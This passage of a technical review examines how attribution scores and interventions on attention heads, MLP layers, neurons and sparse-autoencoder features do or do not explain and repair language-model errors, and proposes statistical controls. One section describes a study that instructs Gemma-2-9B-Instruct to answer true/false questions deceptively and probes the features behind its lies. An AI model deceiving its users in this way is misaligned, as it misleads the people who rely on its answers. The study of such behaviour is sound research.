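Suppose nine components have a variance of 1 and one has a variance of 4, so that the total variance V is 13, and suppose the mean margin M is −3. A false positive with a margin of +1 is then 4 above the mean. On such errors, each of the nine small contributions is on average 4 × 1/13 = 0.31 above its own mean, and the large one is 4 × 4/13 = 1.23 above its mean. A ranking by this rise would put the large component first, although no component is defective and the ten contributions just happened to add up to more than zero. A significance test wouldn't prevent this mistake, because with a hundred such errors even the shifts of 0.31 would be about three times their standard error. Over all false positives, whose average margin is about 2,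 the shifts are larger still, at 0.39 and 1.54.

Ablation can also make the large component appear to cause the errors. Suppose "yes" questions are as common as "no" questions and mirror them, with a mean margin of +3, and each component's share of the mean margin equals its share of the variance. About 203 of every 1,000 answers are then wrong. Replacing the large component with its overall mean would correct 51 of these errors, a quarter of the total, but create 92 new ones.

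Part of the selection effect needs no assumption about normal curves or independence. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, studied what happens when researchers test a model's written reasoning only on correctly answered problems. The same algebra applies to scores on errors:

average score on errors − average score on all questions = covariance of the score with being wrong / share of questions answered wrongly

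Anything that links the score to errors, including the difficulty of the question, will therefore raise the score's average on wrong answers. In Pan and Pan's main experiment, keeping only correct answers raised the measured faithfulness of the reasoning by 7.4 percentage points. Differences in the number of arithmetic operations, a rough measure of difficulty, accounted for 42.8% of that increase.

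Completeness makes some increase in the scores unavoidable. If the baseline margin is fixed, the scores must have a higher total on false positives than on correct "no" answers, because the margin is higher on false positives.

### When components are correlated

Contributions are unlikely to be independent in a real model, because all components respond to the same question and later ones read the output of earlier ones. When they are not independent, v(i) in the formula becomes the covariance of contribution i with the whole margin, which includes its covariance with every other contribution. If one small component in the example has a correlation of 0.5 with the large one, its shift at a margin of +1 rises from 0.31 to 0.53, though its own variance is the same. With a correlation of −0.5, the shift is zero.

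Activity is even less reliable than a score, because a component that contributes nothing may be correlated with one that contributes. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they look for the neurons behind an animal's choices. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* (Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues, 2018) discusses monkeys that judged which way they were moving. Neurons in the brain area VIP predicted the monkeys' choices much better than neurons in area MSTd, yet inactivating MSTd impaired performance and inactivating VIP did not. *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements* (Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis, 2014) found in simulations that the same pattern of choice-related activity could come from either noise shared between neurons or the brain's selective use of some neurons. According to *A micro-pool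 model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas*, such activity is better evidence of which other neurons a neuron is connected to than of its role in the decision.

Selecting errors also creates correlations between contributions that were independent. At a margin of exactly +1, the ten contributions must add up to 1, so when one is unusually high, the others tend to be lower. Someone who sorted false positives by their highest-scoring component could easily mistake this pattern for several types of error, each with its own cause.

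### Predicting errors in arithmetic

Scores can predict errors well without explaining them. In each of 13 models, *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* used attribution patching to find the 1% of MLP neurons that scored highest on problems written in digits, such as 44 + 22. The researchers then gave the models the same problems in words and added up those neurons' scores on each problem. The sums were higher on problems the models solved. In English, the correlation with correctness was significant in 12 of the 13 models, with a median of 0.38. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sums accounted for 11.0% of the variation in correctness in English, almost as much as the model's uncertainty about its next token (11.9%), though uncertainty predicted correctness better in Spanish and Italian.

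The researchers also patched the neurons exactly. They inserted the neurons' activations from each problem into the version with plus and minus swapped, and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards its original answer. It moved further on problems the model had solved, and this link was much stronger than it was for random neurons. They conclude that accuracy depends causally on the circuit.

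The patching shows that these neurons affect the model's preference between two answers. But the "original answer" was whatever the model had output, right or wrong, and the experiment didn't try to correct any errors. Weak use of the circuit may have caused the wrong answers, or an earlier failure, such as misreading "forty-four", may have caused both. One could test this on problems that a model solves when they are written in digits but not in words, by copying the circuit's activations from the digit version into the word version. The researchers acknowledge that they have no theory of why their method works.

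A further test on Llama-3.1-8B compared circuits found from digit problems the model solved correctly with circuits found from those it got wrong. Scores on the circuit from correct answers correlated with accuracy on problems written in words at 0.30 to 0.38, while scores on the circuit from errors correlated at only −0.05 to 0.11. Errors may therefore have no common circuit, but the comparison is uneven because it used 1,600 correct answers and 400 errors.

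### Six tests

| Test | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|
| Compare errors with correct answers of similar margin and wording | The component follows confidence or difficulty |
| Select components on half the data and test them on the other half | The difference is due to chance |
| Change random components of similar size and activity | Any disturbance of that size would do the same |
| Count changed answers in both directions | The change breaks as many answers as it corrects |
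| Reword the question so that "yes" and "no" swap | The component favors a word |
| Compare with a shift of the threshold | The component pushes every question the same way |

Matching on the margin removes the selection effect in the ten-component example. At a margin of +1, the large component contributes 0.31 on average, whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no". Matching would detect a component with the same variance whose contribution was unrelated to the correct answer overall, because that contribution would be 1.23 above its mean on false positives and 0.62 below it on correct "yes" answers with the same margin. Matching isn't enough by itself, because it would not detect a constant push like B's.

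Wording needs matching too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) found that rewording the negation in a question, without changing its meaning, could change accuracy by up to 64 percentage points. A component that detects a particular form of negation could be more active on errors without having caused them.

Sorting answers by confidence helps only if one then compares the groups. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, sorted multiple-choice answers by correctness and confidence, and scored attention heads separately in each group. They considered removing heads that either supported confident wrong answers or didn't support confident right ones. A head that supports both equally strongly therefore still qualifies. Such a head may resemble component C from earlier, which strengthens whatever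 answer the model already prefers.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes selecting and testing on the same data as circular analysis, or "double dipping". Even if none of 1,600 heads really differed between errors and correct answers, we would expect the top head to differ by more than three standard errors by chance. That difference would disappear on new questions. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* guards against this in one experiment by fixing the place and rule of the intervention before collecting new questions. It also compares each intervention with four random ones of the same size.

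For sparse-autoencoder features, random controls also have to be active on the questions. Zeroing an inactive feature changes nothing, so almost any active feature would look unusually important compared with inactive controls.

A test should count both the wrong answers an intervention corrects and the right answers it loses. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that suppressing hazard-related concepts in a medical model corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but lost 25 of 47 correct detections. Suppressing random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29. These counts cover only patients who had a hazard. A general push towards "hazard" would cause new false alarms among the other patients, so a full count needs all four outcomes. A useful summary, suggested by Hasan and colleagues, is the lower of a model's accuracies on "yes" and "no" questions. By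 this measure, only 9 of their 29 models beat chance.

Dong and colleagues tested for a preference between words by asking models both whether using a tool was wise and whether it was a mistake. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, reluctance to use the tool was mostly a preference for the word "No". Changing the labels can reveal the same problem in an intervention. In *Many Perturbations*, one patch pushed the model towards option D. After the researchers relabelled the options so that B was correct, the model answered correctly without the patch, but the patch still pushed it towards D, making its answer wrong.

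The threshold comparison takes almost no computation. A researcher chooses a constant on the selection half of the data, adds it to every margin in the test half, and checks whether changing the component does any better than the constant. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, using LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 image questions. The best constant raised accuracy from 85.49% to 86.86%, more than any of three contrastive decoding methods did. They chose the constant on the same questions they tested it on, but tuning a single number on 9,000 questions gives little unfair advantage. Dong and colleagues found that a constant did as well as steering the model's activations in 19 of 20 comparisons.

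Bendre and colleagues also checked whether each method pushed false positives away from "yes" more than it pushed correct "yes" answers. One method scored 0.69 on this, where 0.5 is chance. But it pushed both groups towards "yes", raising the margin by an average of 1.61 for false positives and 3.11 for correct "yes" answers. A component's effect therefore has to differ between the groups and point in the right direction.

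### Testing necessity and sufficiency

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, turn necessity and sufficiency into measurements. Their prompts contain 200 symbols, some B and some C, and the researchers record how the logit difference between two answer words changes when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150. Neither word is correct. They then alter a set of attention heads in two ways, by setting the heads' outputs to zero and by replacing them with their averages from prompts with the other count:

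removal score = 1 − |effect left after zeroing| / |original effect|

recovery score = 1 − |original effect − change from patching| / |original effect|

Suppose the original effect is 2. If zeroing the heads leaves an effect of 0.5, the removal score is 0.75. If patching high-count averages into low-count prompts raises the logit difference by 1.6, the recovery score is 0.8. A rise of 2.4 would also score 0.8, because overshooting lowers the score.

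Pythia-410M has 384 heads. Sets of one to 12 of them had removal scores of 0.66 to 0.92 and recovery scores of 0.76 to 0.97, depending on the order of the symbols. Random heads from the same layers scored below 0.1 on both. High recovery doesn't mean the heads could do the task alone, because the rest of the model keeps running. Li and colleagues selected and tested the heads on separate batches, but in three of the four symbol orders the prompts for each count were identical, so only the random order provided new prompts.

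They then tried a task with correct answers. The model read 16 reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and said whether more of them supported one state than the other. Each question also appeared with the two states swapped, which reversed the correct answer. The model answered 77% of the questions correctly, but got both versions right in only 60% of pairs. Zeroing eight heads chosen from the symbol prompts, this time with "yes" and "no" as the answer words, lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers.

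So these heads help produce right answers, though Li and colleagues can't tell whether they weigh the reports or just write "yes" or "no". The experiment didn't test what causes wrong answers, but the same two scores could be used to study that. The effect to explain would be the margin of a false positive minus the margin of a similar question that the model correctly answers "no". If a component is responsible for this difference, zeroing it in both runs should shrink the difference, and copying its value from the false positive into the correct run should raise the correct run's margin. Component B would score zero on both measures, because it has the same value in both runs. A component that happened to be high on one false positive could still pass, so it would have to pass again on new pairs.

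## Does changing the highest-scoring components correct wrong answers?

Changing the highest-scoring components usually corrects only a small share of wrong answers, and it often makes correct answers wrong. Most published experiments chose components without using gradients, so they are better evidence about how hard errors are to correct than about gradient-based scores.

### Layers that push towards the wrong sign

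When a model computes the determinant of a matrix, it sometimes writes a minus where a plus belongs and then does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* studied such errors in five models. The researchers gave each model its own written solution up to the wrong sign, changed some components, and checked whether the model preferred the other sign. They chose the components by direct logit attribution, which needs no gradient.

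Ablating Qwen-2.5-72B's top-ranked attention head corrected no errors, and neither did zeroing every head in that layer at once. The MLP layers near the end of the model had larger direct contributions, so the researchers also edited five of them, removing the part of their output that favors plus over minus or the reverse. Doing this to one layer at a time lowered Qwen's lead by at most 0.46. Doing it to all five lowered the lead by 2.52 and changed the sign in 24 of 147 cases, compared with an average of 2.1 cases for random sets of five layers.

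The table gives the results of the five-layer removal for determinants, on cases not used to choose the layers. The numbers in brackets are for random sets of layers.

| Model | Average change in the wrong sign's lead | Wrong signs changed | Correct signs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.25 | 41 of 192 (11.5) | not tested |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | −2.52 | 24 of 147 (2.1) | not tested |
| Gemma-3-27B | −1.24 | 22 of 126 (5.5) | 15 of 138 (7.0) |
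| Mistral-Small-24B | −0.32 | 11 of 142 (4.0) | 16 of 122 (2.7) |
| Phi-4-14B | −0.19 | 2 of 150 (3.4) | 1 of 149 (2.6) |

In four of the models, the chosen layers clearly mattered more than random ones. But in Mistral, removing them made more correct signs wrong than it corrected, and in Phi, removing them did no better than chance.

The researchers then tried a stronger intervention, aimed only at minus signs. At about two of the chosen layers, they subtracted three times the part of the output that favors minus, so that a push of 1 towards minus became a push of 2 towards plus. In Llama, this changed 42 of 121 minus signs in wrong solutions, but nine of those signs had been right, so only 33 of the changes were repairs. It also broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs, but none of 72 correct plus signs. In Qwen, it repaired 11 of 39 wrong minus signs and broke 66 of 159 correct ones. Across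 all the models, a change of the same size in a random direction altered only one sign in 923 cases.

So the intervention specifically affected minus signs, whether they were right or wrong. Two of Qwen's layers push towards minus regardless of which sign the model goes on to write, much like component B in the earlier examples. Llama's layer 79 supports whichever sign is already ahead, like component C. Both kinds of layer behave the same way in correct solutions as in wrong ones, which is why weakening them breaks correct answers.

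These results also concern a single sign. It is less certain whether correcting that sign would lead to the right final answer, because the researchers couldn't score complete solutions on a large scale.

### Features that predict errors

Nourbakhsh and colleagues looked for sparse-autoencoder features behind multiple-choice errors in two small Gemma 3 models. They trained simple classifiers to predict errors from the features' activations and discarded features that mostly followed the option letters, the wording of the prompt or the topic. They then used direct logit attribution to choose 55 features, and did not use the gradient of the model's margin at any step.

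They changed one feature at a time, on up to ten test prompts where it was most active. They tried five changes to each feature: setting it to zero, setting it to its mean, and raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. In the text of the question or the options, changing the selected features corrected 0.189% of initially wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random active features. The 95% interval for the difference, 0.024 to 0.257 percentage points, excludes zero.

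Two facts weaken this threefold advantage. First, the selected features corrected answers in 35 trials but broke correct ones in 36, so there was no net gain. Second, each combination of feature and prompt counts five times, once for each change. When each combination counts only once, the selected features corrected 14 answers and the random ones eight, or about 0.38% and 0.29% of the combinations where the model was initially wrong. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from features that corrected the same prompt under several of the five changes.

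At the final token of the prompt, where the model chooses its answer, changing the selected features moved the margin between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one by an average of 0.154, less than the 0.237 for random features. Features selected by a rival method, HalluSAE, moved this margin by 1.76, but changing them corrected five answers and made nine correct answers wrong in 3,650 trials. Nearly all of those features had failed the test for following letters, format or topic. A component can therefore have a large effect on the margin without being useful for correcting errors.

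In one medical triage experiment, Basu and colleagues found that changing the highest-scoring features had no effect. Qwen 2.5 7B had missed 79 of 144 hazards in patient descriptions. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 and found 3,695 features whose activity differed between hazardous and harmless cases. They chose the 20 with the strongest statistical association, again without gradients, and set them to their average values on hazards that the model had detected. This corrected none of the 79 misses and lost none of the 65 correct detections. Doubling the values or using random features also changed nothing.

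The researchers had more success with a direction in the residual stream. They subtracted the average activation for missed hazards from the average for detected ones at layer 23, then added this difference, scaled to various strengths, to the model's activations. At strength 1, it corrected five misses and lost five detections, while a random direction corrected seven and lost seven. At strength 10, it corrected 19 misses and lost four detections. They ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at that strength, but at strength 5 a random direction corrected three misses and lost nine detections.

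This is one of the better results for repair, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers tested the direction on the same patients they used to calculate it. Like the study's counts described earlier, these counts leave out patients without a hazard.

Some of the misses may not have been the model's errors. The researchers classified the model's free-text answers with a keyword search, which often failed to recognize advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raised the share of hazards detected from 45.1% to 72.9%, or about 40 more patients. About half of the 79 misses therefore seem to have come from misreading the model's answers, and changing the model's components is the wrong way to correct those.

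### Features with large gradients

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used gradients when choosing what to remove. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. The margin was the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False", so the task is very close to a yes-or-no question.

They ranked 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features twice, once by the average size of the margin's gradient with respect to each feature and once by how closely each feature's direction matched that of a probe that separates true from false statements. They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how many answers changed.

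| Features removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Top features by gradient | 5.4% |
| Top features by match with the probe | 6.1% |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Top features by contribution to the probe, including activation | 17.6% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

Changing the features with the largest gradients altered nearly seven times as many answers as changing random ones, so the gradient was informative. But the ranking ignores activation, so this result doesn't test gradient-times-activation. As Tiwari and colleagues point out, a feature with a large gradient may hardly ever be active.

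Their ranking also ignores the gradient's sign, which may explain why removing more features eventually changed fewer answers. When they removed features that were high in both rankings, the share of changed answers rose to 31% with 96 features, then fell to 10% with 126. The last features removed had pushed the margin the other way, so removing them partly cancelled the effect of removing the others.

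The changes didn't make the answers more accurate. In one test on 800 statements, removing the 16 features high in both rankings turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, which implies that about 74 of the 90 changed answers became incorrect and 16 became correct.

The features clearly affect the choice between "True" and "False", but whether removing them counts as a repair depends on which label one treats as correct. The instruction was to deceive, and the same intervention raised obedience to that instruction from about 60% to 67%.

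At least 70 of the 86 answers that changed from "True" to "False" were about true statements, although true statements accounted for no more than 45% of the model's original "True" answers. The features may carry information about which statements are true, as Tiwari and colleagues believe. Or the model may have been less sure of "True" for those statements because it had been told to lie about them, in which case lowering every margin by the same amount would change the same answers. Comparing the effects of removing the features and shifting the threshold would help to distinguish between these explanations.

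### "Good" and "bad" neurons

The most encouraging results for a gradient-based score come from Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*. They turned four language tasks, including sentiment classification and commonsense reasoning, into questions with four options. For each neuron in the MLP layers, they computed integrated gradients of the correct option's probability among the four, using a baseline of zero.

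This score is conditioned on the correct label, so "good" neurons push towards the correct answer and "bad" ones push away from it. To reduce the influence of lucky guesses, the researchers presented each question in three versions with the options shuffled. They also discarded neurons that were good on one question and bad on another. They chose the neurons using only five questions per task and tested them on 100 others, again with three versions of each.

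To improve a model, they doubled the activations of good neurons and set those of bad neurons to zero, changing 100 neurons in total. The table shows the average relative increase in accuracy over the four tasks, so a gain of 16.7% would take a model from 50% to about 58% accuracy.

| Model | Good neurons doubled | Bad neurons zeroed | Both | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B | 14.3% | 10.8% | 16.7% | 0.7% |
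| Baichuan 2-7B | 19.3% | 19.3% | 22.8% | 0.5% |
| LLaMA 2-13B | 7.9% | 3.7% | 9.2% | 0.6% |

These gains are on new questions and are much larger than those from random neurons. The column for bad neurons is the most relevant to this section's question because it shows the effect of removing the components that oppose the correct answer. Removing only these components raised accuracy by more than a tenth in the two smaller models.

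The figures for "both" are probably somewhat too high. Li and colleagues tried eleven mixtures of good and bad neurons and reported the best one, which inflates the result if they chose it by its score on the test questions. That choice can't explain the gains from good or bad neurons alone, however.

A larger gap is that they reported only the net change in accuracy. A model that goes from 150 to 175 correct answers out of 300 may have corrected 25 errors and made no new ones, or corrected 100 and made 75 new ones. The second case would suggest that the change disturbed the model in a way that happened to help on balance, rather than repairing whatever caused the errors. Some of the gain could also come from reducing a preference for particular letters. Shuffling the options prevents such a preference from looking like knowledge of the answer, but a model can still become more accurate by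 guessing "A" less often.

Making the models worse was also much easier than improving them. Zeroing the good neurons and doubling the bad ones lowered accuracy by 51%, 54% and 33% in the three models. A large drop in accuracy after removing a component is therefore weak evidence that strengthening it would correct many errors.

### Errors with a known source

Researchers are more likely to correct an error when they know where it comes from. In *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt gave models example questions with false labels before asking a new question, and the models often copied the false pattern. The researchers found attention heads in late layers that attended to the false labels and repeated them. Removing five of these heads from the model GPT-J closed, on average, more than a third of the gap between its accuracy after false examples and its accuracy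 after correct ones. The removal had little effect when the examples were correct.

They chose the heads by what the heads attended to, not by gradients, but the result is still a useful contrast with the sign errors. A head that copies labels does harm when the labels are false and turned out to be unnecessary when they were true, whereas many correct answers depend on the layers that favor minus.

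In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted faults in image classifiers and tested whether explanations could reveal them. Attribution methods could reveal that a classifier relied on an image's background, but couldn't reliably identify training images with the wrong label. People who saw the attributions still relied mainly on a model's predictions to judge whether it was faulty. The experiments used attributions for input pixels and didn't change any internal components, so they tested whether attributions help diagnose faults, not whether they help repair them.

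Tan and colleagues studied ordinary failures rather than planted faults, using four benchmarks for instruction following, mathematics, programming and agent tasks. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led the model to the right result. They found a suitable pair in only 17% to 41% of failures, mostly because no alternative token worked in the others. They then attributed the difference between the two tokens' logits, using a modified form of gradient times input.

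When the researchers examined the scores for the prompt's tokens, they found a plausible reason for the error in most of the failures they analyzed outside mathematics. Most often, the model gave too little weight to a relevant token. For example, a small model asked not to use any commas gave almost no weight to the word "commas", and used one. In mathematics, many failures remained unexplained even after the researchers traced the scores through the model's layers.

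Masking an average of about two of the highest-scoring prompt tokens was enough to stop the model from preferring the wrong token. This is good evidence that those prompt tokens mattered. But moving away from a wrong token doesn't always lead to the right one, and masking part of a prompt can remove information the model needs. The experiment also changed the input rather than an internal component, so it doesn't show whether we could use the same scores to find a head or neuron worth changing.

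A second argument in the paper is weaker. Larger models corrected many of the small model's errors, and their scores shifted towards the correct token. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that the larger models had improved for the right reasons. But scores of this kind add up approximately to the logit difference, so they have to shift towards the correct token overall, whatever the reason for the improvement.

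### Why do repairs fail?

A repair can fail even if the score was right. The table lists several possible reasons, each with an experiment that could help detect it.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen component had little effect | Compare it with random components | It changes the margin no more than they do |
| Many components share the effect | Remove them together | The joint effect is about the sum of the separate ones |
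| Later components compensate | Remove it while holding later components at their original outputs | Its effect grows |
| The change was too small | Compare the change in margin with the margin itself | The margin shrinks but keeps its sign |
| The component does the same thing in right and wrong answers | Copy its value from a similar question answered correctly | Almost nothing changes |

For some sign errors, a head's direct contribution clearly failed to predict the effect of zeroing it. In Phi, one head directly contributed 2.89 logits to the wrong sign, more than any MLP layer. Zeroing it lowered the wrong sign's lead by only 0.46, and that effect vanished when the researchers repeated the experiment. In Gemma, two late heads contributed almost nothing directly, but in a second task, integration by parts, zeroing one lowered the wrong sign's lead by 0.45 and zeroing the other raised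 it by 0.51. These heads act through later MLP layers. A gradient-based score would include such indirect effects, so it might have produced a better shortlist.

In Qwen, single layers had small effects and five together had a large one, which suggests that several components contribute. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* also interprets this pattern as self-repair, but there is little support for that in the figures, because adding the separate effects may explain most of the joint effect. The strongest layer's separate effect was 0.46 and the second strongest was 0.42, so the five could add up to as much as 2.14, compared with a joint effect of 2.52. In Llama on integration by parts, the two strongest layers had separate effects of 3.46 and 2.62, which account for 6.08 of the joint effect of 7.09.

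Basu and colleagues also attribute their null result to compensation by later layers, but they infer this from the lack of change in the answers. Their intervention may instead have been too weak, since they changed only 20 features and the autoencoder had an average of 1,455 active per token. Measuring the disturbance at each later layer would distinguish the two explanations, because compensation would shrink an initially large disturbance, while a weak intervention would produce a small one from the start.

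A simpler obstacle is that the wrong answer often leads by a large margin. In Phi, the wrong sign led by a median of 17.8 logits. A combined intervention on MLP layers and attention heads lowered the lead by an average of 6.70 but didn't change any of the signs. In the multiple-choice study, the Gemma 3 models gave the strongest wrong answer a probability of at least 0.7 in more than nine out of ten errors. That left at most 0.3 for the correct answer, so the margin was at least ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Changing a selected feature in the question or options moved the margin by an average of only 0.19, so even changes in the right direction could correct few of these errors.

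Making the change larger can reveal whether a component is able to control the answer, but the results for minus signs show the risk. A large enough change can alter almost any answer, including correct ones, and whether it corrects a wrong answer no longer depends on what caused the error.

Copying activations from correct solutions is a better test of whether a component behaves differently when the model is wrong. In the sign experiments, replacing a layer's output with its average from correct solutions repaired almost no errors. The researchers explain that the layers that always favor minus had the same output in right and wrong solutions, so the replacement added nothing new. This suggests that the difference between right and wrong solutions lies elsewhere. Using a matched solution instead of an average would make the test stronger, because averaging also removes information about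 the particular problem.

Qwen's layers might explain the difference. Layer 77 pushes towards plus, most strongly when the model goes on to write a plus. According to the researchers, the model makes an error when nothing sufficiently opposes its usual push towards minus. If so, the fault is in a component that contributes too little, and removing the components with the highest scores towards the wrong answer would leave that fault in place. The small model that ignored the word "commas" may have failed similarly.

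Repairing such an error means strengthening a component, as Li and colleagues did by doubling the good neurons. But doubling has no effect on a component whose activation is zero. One would instead have to copy in that component's activation from a similar question that the model answered correctly. A score that uses the similar question as its baseline could help find such components.
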